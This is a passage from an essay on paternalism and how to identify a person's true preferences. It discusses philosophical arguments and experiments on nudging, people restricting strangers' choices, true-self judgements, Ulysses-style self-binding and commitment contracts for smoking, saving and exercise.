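Sugden replied in 2018 that even this assumed too much. Suppose that shortly before the operation, Thomas looks at a medical website that stresses the risks. He may now wish he had refused. The doctor and the website each gave him a way of looking at the decision, but neither gave him a settled preference. A supporter who wants to follow Thomas's own judgement therefore has to decide which of his judgements to follow.

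The two also disagreed about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said yes. Sugden objected that even a very minor issue was enough for a yes, and that the question began by telling people that many others have such issues, which is itself a nudge. He thought it better to look at how often people restrict themselves when they can. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. That is only one user in 900 each week, but nearly 6% over a year if nobody locked their account twice. Many of the others probably don't think they have a problem, so the betting figures don't support either side much.

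### Joe at the mirror

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had endorsed preference purification in 2012, argued that it doesn't need an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks that we can infer that Joe prefers fruit just from what matters most to him, and that Joe can confirm or dispute our account.

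In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) respond by adding to the story. Their Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. In front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he would be just as sorry if he had too little money for the cake and had to eat the fruit. If we ask him which situation brings out his true self, his answer may well depend on which one he is in.

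Each side is probably right about the version of Joe it describes. A friend can often find out which version fits him by asking what he prefers in the queue, at the mirror and again after lunch, rather than only at the mirror. If he gives the same answer each time, his preference doesn't depend on the context, and nobody needs to imagine an inner agent to explain it.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, also defends purification without an inner agent, using the idea of structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, whereas procedural rationality concerns how the person reasons. A supporter can notice that two of Joe's attitudes clash without supposing that some part of Joe has already worked out the answer. This is a good reply to the complaint about psychology. But the supporter still needs to know which attitude Joe should change, since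 changing either could make him consistent.

### Ranking only what never conflicts

Perhaps a supporter could avoid taking sides by ranking options only where a person's choices agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose such a rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Their relation xP\*y means, roughly, that the person never chooses y when x is available, in which case x counts as better for that person.

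Suppose one student had both median valuations from the mug experiment. He would choose the mug if the alternative was less than $3.12 and the money if it was more than $7.12, however the experimenters put the question. The rule therefore ranks the mug against sums in those two ranges, but not against sums between $3.12 and $7.12.

The same thing happens in the earlier example of present bias, where β is 0.6 and a person plans to wait for 12 units on day 11 but takes 8 units when day 10 arrives. The rule ranks neither option above the other. It would rank them only if the day-10 reward were so small that the person always chose to wait, or so large that they never did, and in those cases a supporter would have no conflict to resolve.

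The rule can still identify waste. At every point, the person would choose 12 units on day 11 over 9 units on the same day. A savings scheme that gets people to wait but takes a quarter of their reward is therefore worse than one that gets them to wait and lets them keep all of it.

Bernheim and Rangel describe their rule as the most discerning one that "never overrules choice", but they allow refinements that overrule some choices. A supporter may set aside a choice if something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out what they wanted to do. Waiting counts as better if the supporter sets aside the day-10 choice, and the 8 units count as better if the supporter sets aside the earlier choices.

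But the person on day 10 understands both rewards. Saying that temptation stops them from doing what they want assumes that they want to wait, which is the point in dispute. Hédoin interprets Bernheim and Rangel's approach as weighing a person's different selves. On that reading, discarding a choice gives one of the selves no weight. Bernheim later proposed a stricter test, which counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstands what the options will lead to. Under this test, the man who thinks that petrol is gin is making a mistake, but the person on day 10 is not.

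In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman criticise behavioural economists for treating a person's more patient preference as the true one when the evidence shows only that the person's preferences are inconsistent. They also argue that even policymakers who correctly identify which choices are biased know too little to correct the biases. Policymakers would need to know how strong each person's bias is, how it interacts with the person's other biases, and what the person is already doing about it.

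In the day-10 example, the effect of a tax depends on how strong the person's bias is. Suppose a government taxes the early reward by 1 unit, leaving 7. Someone with a β of 0.6 values waiting at 7.2, so they now wait and get the full 12 units. Someone with a β of 0.5 values waiting at only 6, so they still take the early reward and end up with 1 unit less. Better data on the strength of people's bias could help the government set the tax, but it won't show that the government is right to want people to wait.

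### Many sets of wants fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing behaviour can never be enough to identify what someone wants. They were interested in machines that learn people's goals by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer. They describe a person in two parts. The reward function, R, is how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is what the person does in every situation, a planner and a reward function fit the person when:

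p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would turn those wants into that behaviour. The proof is very short, because there is always a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants.

In the day-10 example, an observer sees the person choose to wait on day 0 and choose the smaller reward on day 10. Each of these five accounts fits both choices.

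| What the person wants | How they make choices | What a supporter should do on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The larger reward, on both days | Temptation misleads them on day 10 | Hold them to the plan |
| The earlier reward, on both days | Distance misleads them on day 0 | Let them take it |
| To wait when asked on day 0, and to take the early reward on day 10 | They make no mistakes | Let them take it |
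| The opposite of whatever they choose | They always pick the worse option | Stop them |
| Nothing | They act out of habit | It doesn't matter |

The last three accounts are versions of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples. In the third, R is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The fourth reverses both the wants and the planner, so the predicted behavior stays the same.

Watching for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking the person wouldn't help either, because answering is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies. Alexander found it absurd to suppose that an alcoholic would attend meetings for three years just to hide a preference for drinking. He was right, but he was relying on a view of how people normally work that he couldn't have got from the alcoholic's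 behaviour alone.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data, but the same rule doesn't identify a person's true preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that describes everything a person does becomes only slightly longer if it adds that they want to do all of it. A realistic account has to include which biases the person has, when these operate and how strongly, so it is probably longer. They argue for this last step without proving it, and their results depend on using a reasonable programming language. But even if the realistic account were the shortest, its exact reverse would be about equally short.

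Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently make such assumptions all the time, since they judge each other's mistakes and often agree. But they don't always agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

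A supporter can safely dismiss the last two accounts in the table, because nobody seriously thinks that people want the opposite of everything they choose. That makes the theorem less alarming, but people do argue about the first three accounts.

### A standard that comes from the person

The best reply to the charge that supporters impose their own values is that they can take their standard from the person they are helping. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, compares two medical cases. In the first, a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood, but a doctor gives it anyway because the doctor's society generally regards religious beliefs as mistaken. Ben-Moshe calls this external paternalism because the standard comes from outside the patient.

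The second case concerns Mr. R., a man of forty-two who breaks his neck in a fall from a horse. He is paralysed from the neck down and will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with his mind unimpaired, he tells his wife "we should let me go" and asks the doctors to disconnect the ventilator. But two years earlier, he had considered just such an accident and told her he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks that the trauma has distorted his judgement and that the doctors should refuse. This is internal paternalism, because the intern appeals to Mr. R.'s own values.

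An internal standard can come from a person's "true self", meaning the values they hold most strongly and centrally, or from their "ideal self", meaning what they would value with more imagination or consistency. Ben-Moshe thinks paternalism based on such a standard is easiest to justify when the person could also come to accept the standard by thinking it through.

This last condition partly answers Berlin, because it gives Mr. R. a chance to prove the intern wrong. If he talks things over for a long time and still wants to die, Ben-Moshe thinks the doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants. To keep insisting otherwise might be "mere bluff". Ben-Moshe also suggests the doctors should have to explain their reasoning to people who can hold them accountable.

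If the standard is internal, it should sometimes go against what the supporter wants. Ben-Moshe accepts this. If a Jehovah's Witness suddenly agreed to a transfusion, the change would be some reason to doubt that the choice was fully his own. A doctor who questions Mr. R.'s request but gives the Witness the transfusion without hesitation is applying her own values.

We can test the intern's reasoning by reversing Mr. R.'s two statements. Suppose he had always said that he would rather die than live paralysed, and now asks to live. Hardly any doctor would switch off the ventilator for the sake of his true self. One good reason not to is that he can still choose to die later, whereas the doctors can't undo his death. But that reason applies to any patient, so it doesn't come from Mr. R.'s values. The intern is probably relying on it in the original case too.

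Even with an internal standard, someone must decide which of a person's values to use. Mr. R. was healthy when he said he would never prefer death, so he was guessing about a life he had not experienced. A rule that long-held, central values outrank new ones would count against the woman who finds at fifty that her vows mean nothing to her. Ben-Moshe recognises that people's core values can change, and warns that supporters may be projecting their own values.

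Doctors can talk to their patients, but governments that nudge millions of people can't talk to each of them. The philosopher Danny Scoccia argues that advocates of nudging neglect the actual preferences of the people they want to nudge. Engelen and Ivanković defend nudging in *What I Really, Really Want*, but they also think its advocates have mostly assumed what people's true preferences are. They believe governments can do better by using surveys and by looking for situations in which people predictably form false beliefs or judge badly. They take true preferences to be the more stable and fundamental ones, which express who people are or want to become. Without this idea, they argue, we couldn't make sense of someone failing to live the life they want. If a government gets someone's preferences wrong, that person is still free to ignore the nudge.

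Surveys would be better than guesses. But the freedom to ignore a nudge offers limited protection, as another of Sunstein's examples shows. Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap "Bronze" health plan, prefers it and stays. In a parallel world, she is enrolled by default in an expensive "Gold" plan, prefers that and stays. Neither government could treat her staying as evidence that it had found her true preference.

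Engelen and Ivanković also mention several accounts of what makes a preference true, including Frankfurt's higher-order desires and accounts based on a person's values. These accounts can conflict, as they do for the man who stays up dancing without regret although he thinks he ought to be in bed. A survey could show what he endorses and what he thinks best, but not which should count as his true preference.

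### Whose value judgement?

The imposition charge claims that nobody can identify a person's true preferences without making some value judgement, and that this judgement has to be the supporter's own. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem strongly supports the first claim, at least when the evidence is people's behaviour. It doesn't support the second, because the person being supported can make that judgement.

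Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, corrected one of his own preferences. In one imaginary choice, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble that offered a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. These preferences are inconsistent under his own theory. He redescribed both choices as lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets and saw that, in each choice, the options differed only on the same eleven tickets. He then decided that his second preference had been an error and reversed it.

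Infante and colleagues object that Savage's reflections needn't have led him to the only correct answer. The theory required him to change one of his preferences, but he could have changed the first. They are right, and it would be misleading to say he discovered a preference he had held all along. But Savage made the decision himself. A friend who later bought him lottery tickets based on that decision would be relying on Savage's way of resolving the conflict, even if the friend would have resolved it differently.

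According to Ben-Moshe, the philosopher John Davis has suggested more generally that if someone's preferences conflict, others should respect any third preference the person has about how to resolve the conflict. The man who always orders too much in restaurants has a third preference of this kind, because he regards his evening appetite as a bias.

A critic could reply that the supporter still has to decide to follow the person's own standard. That decision is a value judgement, but it doesn't favour one of the person's wishes just because the supporter likes it. Similarly, a waiter who brings you the fish you ordered is acting on the principle that customers should get what they order, but you still chose the fish.

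Other assumptions are so widely shared that it would be strange to call them the supporter's own. Almost everyone assumes that a shopper who misread a price didn't want to overpay, and the shopper would agree. Berlin's warning has little force in such cases, because the person will normally accept the correction once someone explains it.

The charge is much stronger when the person has no stable view for a supporter to follow. Joe may sincerely give one answer at the mirror and another in the queue, with no settled opinion about which to trust. Sugden would prefer economists to judge policies by the opportunities they give people, without trying to purify anyone's preferences, but a supporter sometimes has to choose on the person's behalf.

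Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient had earlier given inconsistent answers to survey questions about risky treatments. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed adjusting such answers for known biases until they fit the standard theory of choice under risk. Infante and colleagues deny that the adjusted answers are the patient's true preferences. But they don't object to the doctor using them as a tidied-up model of what he said, as long as she doesn't claim to have corrected his errors. When he wakes up, she can explain how she resolved the conflicts in his answers, and he can say if he would have done it differently.

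## Do supporters in fact impose their own values?

A doctor who asks her patient to correct her account of his wishes is using his values as her standard rather than her own. Supporters can do this, but whether they usually do is an empirical question. Everyday cases are poor evidence because people's motives are mixed. A wife who hides her husband's cigarettes may simply dislike the smell, and a voter who wants a tax on alcohol may be worried about drunk drivers.

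Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, removed most such motives by having people decide which options a stranger could choose from. They ran the experiment in Cologne in 2018 with 303 participants as supporters, and another 124 people later took part as choosers.

### Taking options away from a stranger

In each round, the supporter saw a menu of three options. Every option combined a payment today with a payment in six months, and the options with more money today paid less in total. In one of the menus, supporters removed the options this often:

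| Option | Today | In six months | Removed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | 4.3% |
| Middle | €2 | €12 | 8.3% |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | 38.9% |

Supporters had to leave at least one option, and their decision didn't affect their own pay. They could also write the chooser a message, or flag an option with a warning that an earlier participant advised against it. A supporter who merely thought the €4 option foolish could therefore say so and leave it on the menu. The chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available, and received the available option they had ranked highest. Removing an option could therefore only change what the chooser received, not spare them a struggle with temptation.

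Across four such menus, supporters removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% and the most patient one 5%. The more money an option would cost the chooser in total, the more often supporters removed it. About 38% of supporters, whom Ambuehl and colleagues call libertarians, never removed anything. Another 45% removed options only in ways that forced the chooser to be more patient. Few people wrote messages, but those who did tended to write things like "Patience is a virtue."

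When supporters removed options, they said the smaller menu was better for the chooser in 65% of cases. In 26% they said it was worse, which suggests that some of them were careless or confused. Ambuehl and colleagues also had supporters weigh the restriction against small changes in the chooser's participation fee. By that measure, supporters who had removed options valued the benefit to the chooser at only about 5 cents on average.

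Some people might remove options just to have something to do. To check this, the researchers replaced the dated payments with gold and silver tokens, which choosers would exchange for cash the same day, so supporters had no impatience to disapprove of. A gold token was worth €1. A silver token was worth nothing, 50 cents or €1, and only the chooser knew which. Supporters removed at least one option in 23% of these rounds, compared with 40% when the payments had dates, according to the online appendix by Ambuehl and colleagues. Disapproval of impatience therefore probably explains a good part of the restrictions, but supporters still restricted choices more than half as often without it. Some may have wanted to even out the choosers' earnings.

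### Was it temptation they objected to?

Economists who want to protect people from their own impatience usually attribute it to present bias, the pull of immediate rewards. A supporter who wants to correct for this bias has no reason to interfere when someone is choosing between two future payments.

In some rounds, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed every payment by a week. This made supporters more patient when choosing for themselves, and they took an average of 31 cents less of the early money. They also expected choosers to take 23 cents less. Yet they were no more willing to let choosers take the early money and, if anything, became slightly stricter.

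A chooser who would rather have €5 next week and €1 six months later than wait for the full €15 isn't tempted by immediate cash, and may want the same thing when calm. Supporters who remove that option anyway are not siding with the chooser's considered judgement. They seem to think that patience is good for people whether or not those people agree, which is ends paternalism.

### Supporters listen to what people say about themselves

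If supporters simply imposed their own standards, their decisions would not depend on what the chooser was like. In another part of the experiment, each chooser picked one of four self-descriptions: patient and happy about it, impatient and happy about it, patient but often regretting their decisions, or impatient but often regretting their decisions. Supporters decided what they would allow each type of chooser.

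The most early money that supporters allowed impatient people was, on average, 31 cents lower for those who had regrets than for those who had none. Supporters gave patient people with regrets almost exactly as much freedom as impatient people without regrets, although they expected the patient people to take about a euro less. So they considered both what people were likely to choose and whether people endorsed choosing that way, which is close to what Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires would imply they should do.

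This deference had limits. Even the contentedly impatient could take only about €3.45 early on average, when the full menu would have allowed €5.

### Projecting mistakes and projecting ideals

A supporter who knows little about a stranger will probably start from their own case, and Ambuehl and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. Suppose Anna always takes the early money and wishes she didn't. In what the researchers call mistakes-projective paternalism, she assumes that strangers share her weakness and removes the early option because she can't resist it herself. Suppose Ben waits for the larger sum and thinks people should live this way. In ideals-projective paternalism, he assumes that strangers share his aspirations, or ought to, and removes the early option because he would never take it.

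The two kinds predict opposite patterns. If supporters mainly project their mistakes, the impatient ones should be the strictest, since they have the most to regret. If supporters mainly project their ideals, the patient ones should be. (This assumes that people who act more patiently tend to have more patient ideals and fewer lapses, which seems reasonable.)

Three to six days before the laboratory session, supporters made choices for themselves online, such as between €8 on the day of the session and €10 some months later. Ambuehl and colleagues ranked them by how long they were willing to wait. Among the 179 supporters in this analysis who sometimes removed options, the most patient allowed choosers €1.04 less early money than the least patient did, about a fifth of the largest difference possible in the experiment. With the libertarians included, the difference was €0.61. Both results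 fit the idea that supporters project their own ideals onto others, and count against the idea that they mostly try to save others from mistakes.

Libertarians seem to have been just as inclined as other supporters to think that what suited them would suit a stranger, but they didn't act on it when they weren't required to pick an option. When Ambuehl and colleagues required everyone to pick a single option for the chooser, the most patient supporters gave choosers about €1.60 less early money than the least patient did, and including the libertarians hardly changed this difference. Libertarians were also no more or less patient than the rest.

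Telling supporters about the chooser didn't eliminate the projection either. Supporters adjusted to which of four self-descriptions the chooser had picked, but for each description, the most patient of the supporters who intervened were stricter than the least patient, by between 68 cents and €1.02.

### Imposing a value or making a bad guess?

Ben might remove the impatient option because he thinks everyone ought to be patient. Or he might think that nearly everyone wants to wait, so anyone who picks the early money has probably clicked the wrong option. The definition of ideals-projective paternalism covers both, but only the first fits the imposition charge. The second is a guess about what the chooser wants, and a decent supporter would give it up on learning it was wrong.

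Supporters did expect others to be like them. The least patient supporters expected choosers to take about €1.27 more early money than the most patient supporters expected. When Ambuehl and colleagues controlled for these predictions, the estimated effect of a supporter's own patience fell by about half, to 54 cents, and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. A further analysis was too imprecise to show how much of the effect is due to the predictions. The experiment is therefore fairly convincing evidence that supporters' interventions follow their own preferences, but much weaker evidence that they knowingly put their own values above the chooser's.

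Assuming that strangers resemble you is also a reasonable way to guess their preferences when you know nothing else about them. When participants chose for themselves from these menus, they took the most patient option 78% of the time, so a patient supporter who assumed that a chooser would want that option was usually right. Supporters who sometimes removed options expected their restrictions to affect about 9.5% of choosers, but the restrictions would have affected only 5.6%.

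Projection harms the minority who are different. Patient supporters expected to constrain no more people than impatient supporters expected to, but their restrictions would have constrained more. Among the most patient quarter of those who intervened, 30% underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

Ambuehl and colleagues tried correcting supporters' guesses by giving 100 additional supporters a free button that would show how a hundred previous choosers had chosen from the full menu. Of those who sometimes removed options, 40% never clicked it, and the others looked in fewer than half the rounds. In this group the most patient supporters were only 29 cents stricter than the least patient. The gap was €1.05 in the comparison group, but this difference could be due to chance, and supporters' predictions had hardly changed.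 The refusal to look seems more telling. A supporter who restricts a stranger's options for the stranger's own good, but won't click a button to find out what strangers want, isn't trying very hard to follow their preferences, although only a few euros were at stake.

None of this shows that patience was wrong for the choosers. Someone who takes €4 now and €2 later gets €9 less than by waiting, and many people would call that a mistake by any standard. But someone else may badly need €4 today. Ambuehl and colleagues deliberately take no position on which choosers the restrictions helped.

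### From a few euros to tobacco taxes

At the end of the session, the researchers asked participants about four policies: higher taxes on alcohol and on tobacco, a new tax on sugary drinks, and tighter restrictions on short-term, high-interest loans. The taxes would apply in Switzerland, so the participants, who lived in Germany, wouldn't have to pay them.

People who had been stricter in the laboratory also supported these policies more, although the relationship was modest. For each extra euro of early money a supporter had allowed, their support for the policies was 0.11 points lower on average, on a scale from −2 to 2. This analysis covered 403 people, including the extra hundred.

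Their own habits mattered too. Smokers' support for the tobacco tax was 0.88 points lower than non-smokers'. People who binge drank more often were less keen on the alcohol tax, and people with a higher body mass index were less keen on the sugar tax. If smokers mostly projected their mistakes, many would want to protect the Swiss from a habit they themselves regret, as Sunstein's Ted presumably would, but on average they didn't.

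However, smokers may oppose the tax because, unlike non-smokers, they know how much people enjoy smoking. Non-smokers may know more about the health risks. People also disagree about whether such taxes work. Ambuehl and colleagues ran a separate survey of Americans that took account of this disagreement, and still found clear signs of ideals-projection for alcohol taxes and compulsory retirement saving, but not for sugary drinks or high-interest loans.

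Most of these participants had no experience of making decisions for other people. Doctors or officials might do better, and Ambuehl and colleagues hope to test such professionals. But they also cite research from 2017 in which professional advisers tended to steer clients towards the options the advisers chose for themselves, so training may not solve the problem.

### Binding people to their own plans

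Supporters in Cologne could only guess the chooser's goal. In *Do Self-Committers Mind Commitment by Others?*, Uhl (2010) let the recipient set the goal and asked whether someone else would enforce it.

Uhl had 190 students in Jena plan when they would come to the laboratory the next morning. They would get €17.50 for arriving between 6.00 and 6.15, and the payment fell steadily to €4 for arriving after 8.15. Each student then decided whether to be bound by the plan. Those who were bound would get nothing if they came later than planned, while those who weren't would get the smaller payment for the later time. Each student also made this decision for a partner, without knowing what the partner wanted. The only clue was whether the partner had said they were often angry at failing to get up as early as planned.

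About 29% of students bound themselves, and 24% bound their partner. Of those who had bound themselves, 47% also bound their partner, compared with 14% of those who had kept their own freedom. So students projected their opinion about whether people should be able to change their minds, even when the goal was entirely the other person's.

But slightly more than half of the students who wanted to be bound left their partner free. Uhl thinks they were torn between the benefits of commitment and a norm against interfering with other people. They may also have been protecting their pay. Leaving the partner free was financially safer, because partners could reward or punish the decision by adjusting the student's pay, and most people could be expected to prefer freedom. Students who had kept their own freedom rewarded partners who left them free and, on average, slightly punished those who bound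 them. Students who had bound themselves rewarded both about equally.

### Which desire is really his?

Supporters often say that they are helping someone's true self, and psychologists have tested how people decide what belongs to it. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) gave people short stories about characters who changed. In one story, a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities now treats them with respect, while other participants read about the opposite change. People were more likely to attribute a change to the character's true self when it was for the better.

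The original studies were fairly small, with 130 and 201 participants. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of them with 803 Americans and found the same pattern. When a character overcame alcoholism, 65% of participants attributed the change to the person's true self, compared with 35% when a character became an alcoholic. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of four good changes to the true self and 2.1 of four bad ones. People are therefore quite willing to believe that someone's true self is bad, though less willing than they are to believe it is good. The pattern was reversed for a story about a boss, where 44% attributed the change for the better to the true self and 59% attributed the change for the worse to it.

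Unlike overcoming alcoholism, which nearly everyone agrees is good, some changes divide liberals and conservatives, so stories about them can show whose values people are using. Some characters became religious, patriotic or monogamous, while others started to support environmental protection or gender equality. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each change came from the character's true self. Liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.1 and the conservative ones 4.9, while conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.6 and the conservative ones 6.6. Both groups gave higher ratings to changes that matched their own politics, and this effect was much larger than in the original study.

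The two groups disagreed less about the liberal changes, probably because these included a greedy person becoming generous and someone ceasing to vandalise abortion clinics. All four averages are also fairly close to the middle of the scale, so participants' politics influenced their judgements but did not determine them.

*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, describes the study closest to a supporter's problem. It is about a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but wants to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to say that the desire belonged to his true self, and conservatives were more likely to say that the belief did. Two friends with different politics could therefore both tell him that they just want him to be himself, but give him opposite advice.

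Frankfurt's theory seems to support the conservative friend's position if the man also wants to be rid of his desire. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) argues that ordinary people don't reason this way. Many people think that an unwilling heroin addict's craving isn't part of her true self, and Frankfurt would explain this by her wish not to have it. But Knobe argues that people will count a desire as part of someone's true self, even if she rejects it, as long as they think the desire is good. If so, they may think they are respecting the addict's view of her craving when they are mostly relying on their own view of heroin.

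De Freitas and colleagues found this way of thinking even in people with a low opinion of humanity, and to a similar degree in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia. They also report that people think this way about things other than human beings. When participants were told about a country where some regions had good laws and others had bad ones, they tended to say that the good laws reflected what the country truly was. Calling something "true" may therefore be partly a way of praising it. A friend who tells a drinker that his sober self is the real one may mean little more than that sobriety is better.

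Still, readers of such stories have little besides their own values to go on. They know that a stranger stopped drinking, but not how long he had wanted to or how he feels about it now. A friend who has watched him go to meetings for three years knows much more. The true-self studies by Newman and colleagues and by Lee and Feldman also didn't ask anyone to help or hinder the character. In the Cologne study, where supporters could affect someone's pay, they treated people who regretted their impatience differently from people who were happy with it.

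## Can a person settle the conflict in advance?

If supporters tend to read their own values into other people's lives, a person can try to prevent this by deciding in advance which of their wishes others should follow. A famous example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be let go. When he hears the song, he begs, and they tighten the ropes.

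In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They can't trust the first one merely because he spoke first, since captains often change their orders and crews normally obey the latest. The case is easy because Ulysses has told them that the song is deadly, that it makes men want to stay, and that it will stop affecting him once the ship is out of earshot.

But the wax would also have blocked out useful warnings. If Ulysses had seen a rock ahead and shouted from the mast, his crew would have taken it for more begging. An arrangement that holds when a person changes their mind for bad reasons will probably also hold in some cases when their reasons are good.

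The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster built an account of self-binding around this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He defined self-binding as making one decision now to increase the chance of carrying out another later. Ulysses knew his weakness and planned around it, which is a kind of rationality that most people can manage. Elster didn't think Ulysses was perfectly rational, since a perfectly rational man could have listened without ropes.

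Elster later had doubts, mainly about extending the idea to politics. In 1979 he had suggested that voters protect themselves against their own impulsiveness by electing representatives whom they can't recall before the next election. A historian, Jens Arup Seip, told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others." Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, found this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions, and pointed out that Ulysses had also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears. Elster (2017), in *My Most Regretted Statements*, withdrew the claim about elections.

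Seip's remark is relevant to private life too. Relatives or doctors may be the ones who want a patient to sign an instruction. And if someone changes enough over forty years, an instruction they wrote at thirty starts to look like an attempt to bind somebody else. A supporter also can't assume that the person was calm when they wrote it. Elster notes that people also bind themselves to anger to get their way, though self-binding is usually thought of as protection against anger.

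### Why should the earlier self have any authority?

Franklin-Hall (2023) argues in *Binding the Self* that a person's earlier instruction can bind her only insofar as it is a better expression of the values she still holds than her later refusal is. On this view, the instruction gains no authority from having come first, or even from her having been calm when she gave it.

Ulysses passes this test. He still cares about getting home while he is tied to the mast, and begging to be untied is a poor way of expressing that. The woman who took religious vows at twenty would fail it if she had asked her friends to keep her in the convent whatever she said later. By fifty she no longer has the values behind that request, so her friends should ignore it.

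*When Suicide is not a Self-Killing* (Dowie, 2024) discusses a harder case, a well-known example of Parfit's. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit land. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Because he expects his ideals to fade, he makes her promise to honour his present views and to regard his older self as someone else. Years later, the older man asks her to let him keep the land.

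If the older man has really lost his socialist values, Franklin-Hall's condition implies that the young man couldn't bind him. Parfit thought the wife might still have reason to keep her promise, because she made it to the young man and the older one may not be able to release her from it. Both could be right, because she might owe it to the young man to refuse even though she wouldn't be refusing for the older man's sake.

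The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thinks people can sometimes cancel an instruction even when their values haven't changed. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one out of weakness, and who then pleads for blood when he is dying. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow, because he is still in charge of his own life and his plea is a fresh decision. But if the accident that made him need blood has also temporarily deranged him, Dworkin thinks the doctors should refuse, because he is unable to make a decision that would cancel the first one.

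In both versions the man wants the blood now and will regret it later, so neither his present wish nor his future regret explains the difference. For Dworkin, the difference is whether the man has the general capacity to run his life by his own values. By this rule, the woman in labour should get her nitrous oxide, and the sailors should let go of Ahab, who had full use of his faculties.

Dworkin's rule is clear, but it seems to give the wrong answer for Ulysses unless the Sirens' song counts as derangement. If the song is only a very strong temptation, his begging is a new decision, and under the rule the crew should untie him and let him die. The rule also makes the outcome depend on a judgement about capacity, which doctors may have to make within minutes.

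### Putting a price on changing your mind

People who don't want anyone to overrule them by force can arrange to pay a penalty if they break their resolution. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested such a contract with smokers on Mindanao in the Philippines. Bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered some of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest. Smokers who accepted could deposit money for six months but not withdraw it, and in most cases a collector visited them every week. At the end of the six months, they took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got all their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity.

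Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 signed. By the end they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income and about what they would have spent on cigarettes in those six months.

A year after the start, the researchers gave surprise tests with no deposits at stake. Smokers offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those in the control group, of whom about 9% to 15% passed, depending on what one assumes about people who didn't take the test. The effect is large given that nine in ten smokers turned the offer down. If the contract helped only those who signed it, it raised their chance of quitting by at least 30 percentage points, though the offer alone may have encouraged some who declined it.

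However, 54 of the 83 signers failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. Only seven of them passed the later test, compared with 14 of the 29 who had passed the first. Many of those who failed had stopped making deposits early on, so the average loss was only about 280 pesos, while successful clients had built up about 1,080. Several who failed also said they had spent less on cigarettes. But someone who signs, keeps smoking as before and loses the money gets an outcome that neither self wanted.

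This also happens with saving. *When Commitment Fails* reports an experiment in which people on low incomes chose their own savings plans and penalties for missing a payment. Their savings rose considerably on average, but 55% defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalties too low to change their behaviour.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues examined whether signing at least shows that someone wants help against their later self. They studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest, asking members to choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so the only good reason to choose it was to put pressure on their later self. Even so, 49% chose it, and 64% chose an easier version that required eight visits.

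The researchers also offered contracts that paid $80 only if the person went to the gym *fewer* than a set number of times. Between 27% and 34% accepted these contracts, even though few gym members need protection from the temptation to exercise. In the version published in 2022, Carrera and colleagues report that about half the people who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less.

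Self-control does not easily explain why someone would want both kinds of contract. Carrera and colleagues suggest that many people misjudge what such contracts are worth to them. Others may accept because they like saying yes, feel some pressure to, or assume that anything they are offered must be valuable. The researchers ruled out the explanation that members had confused the two kinds of contract.

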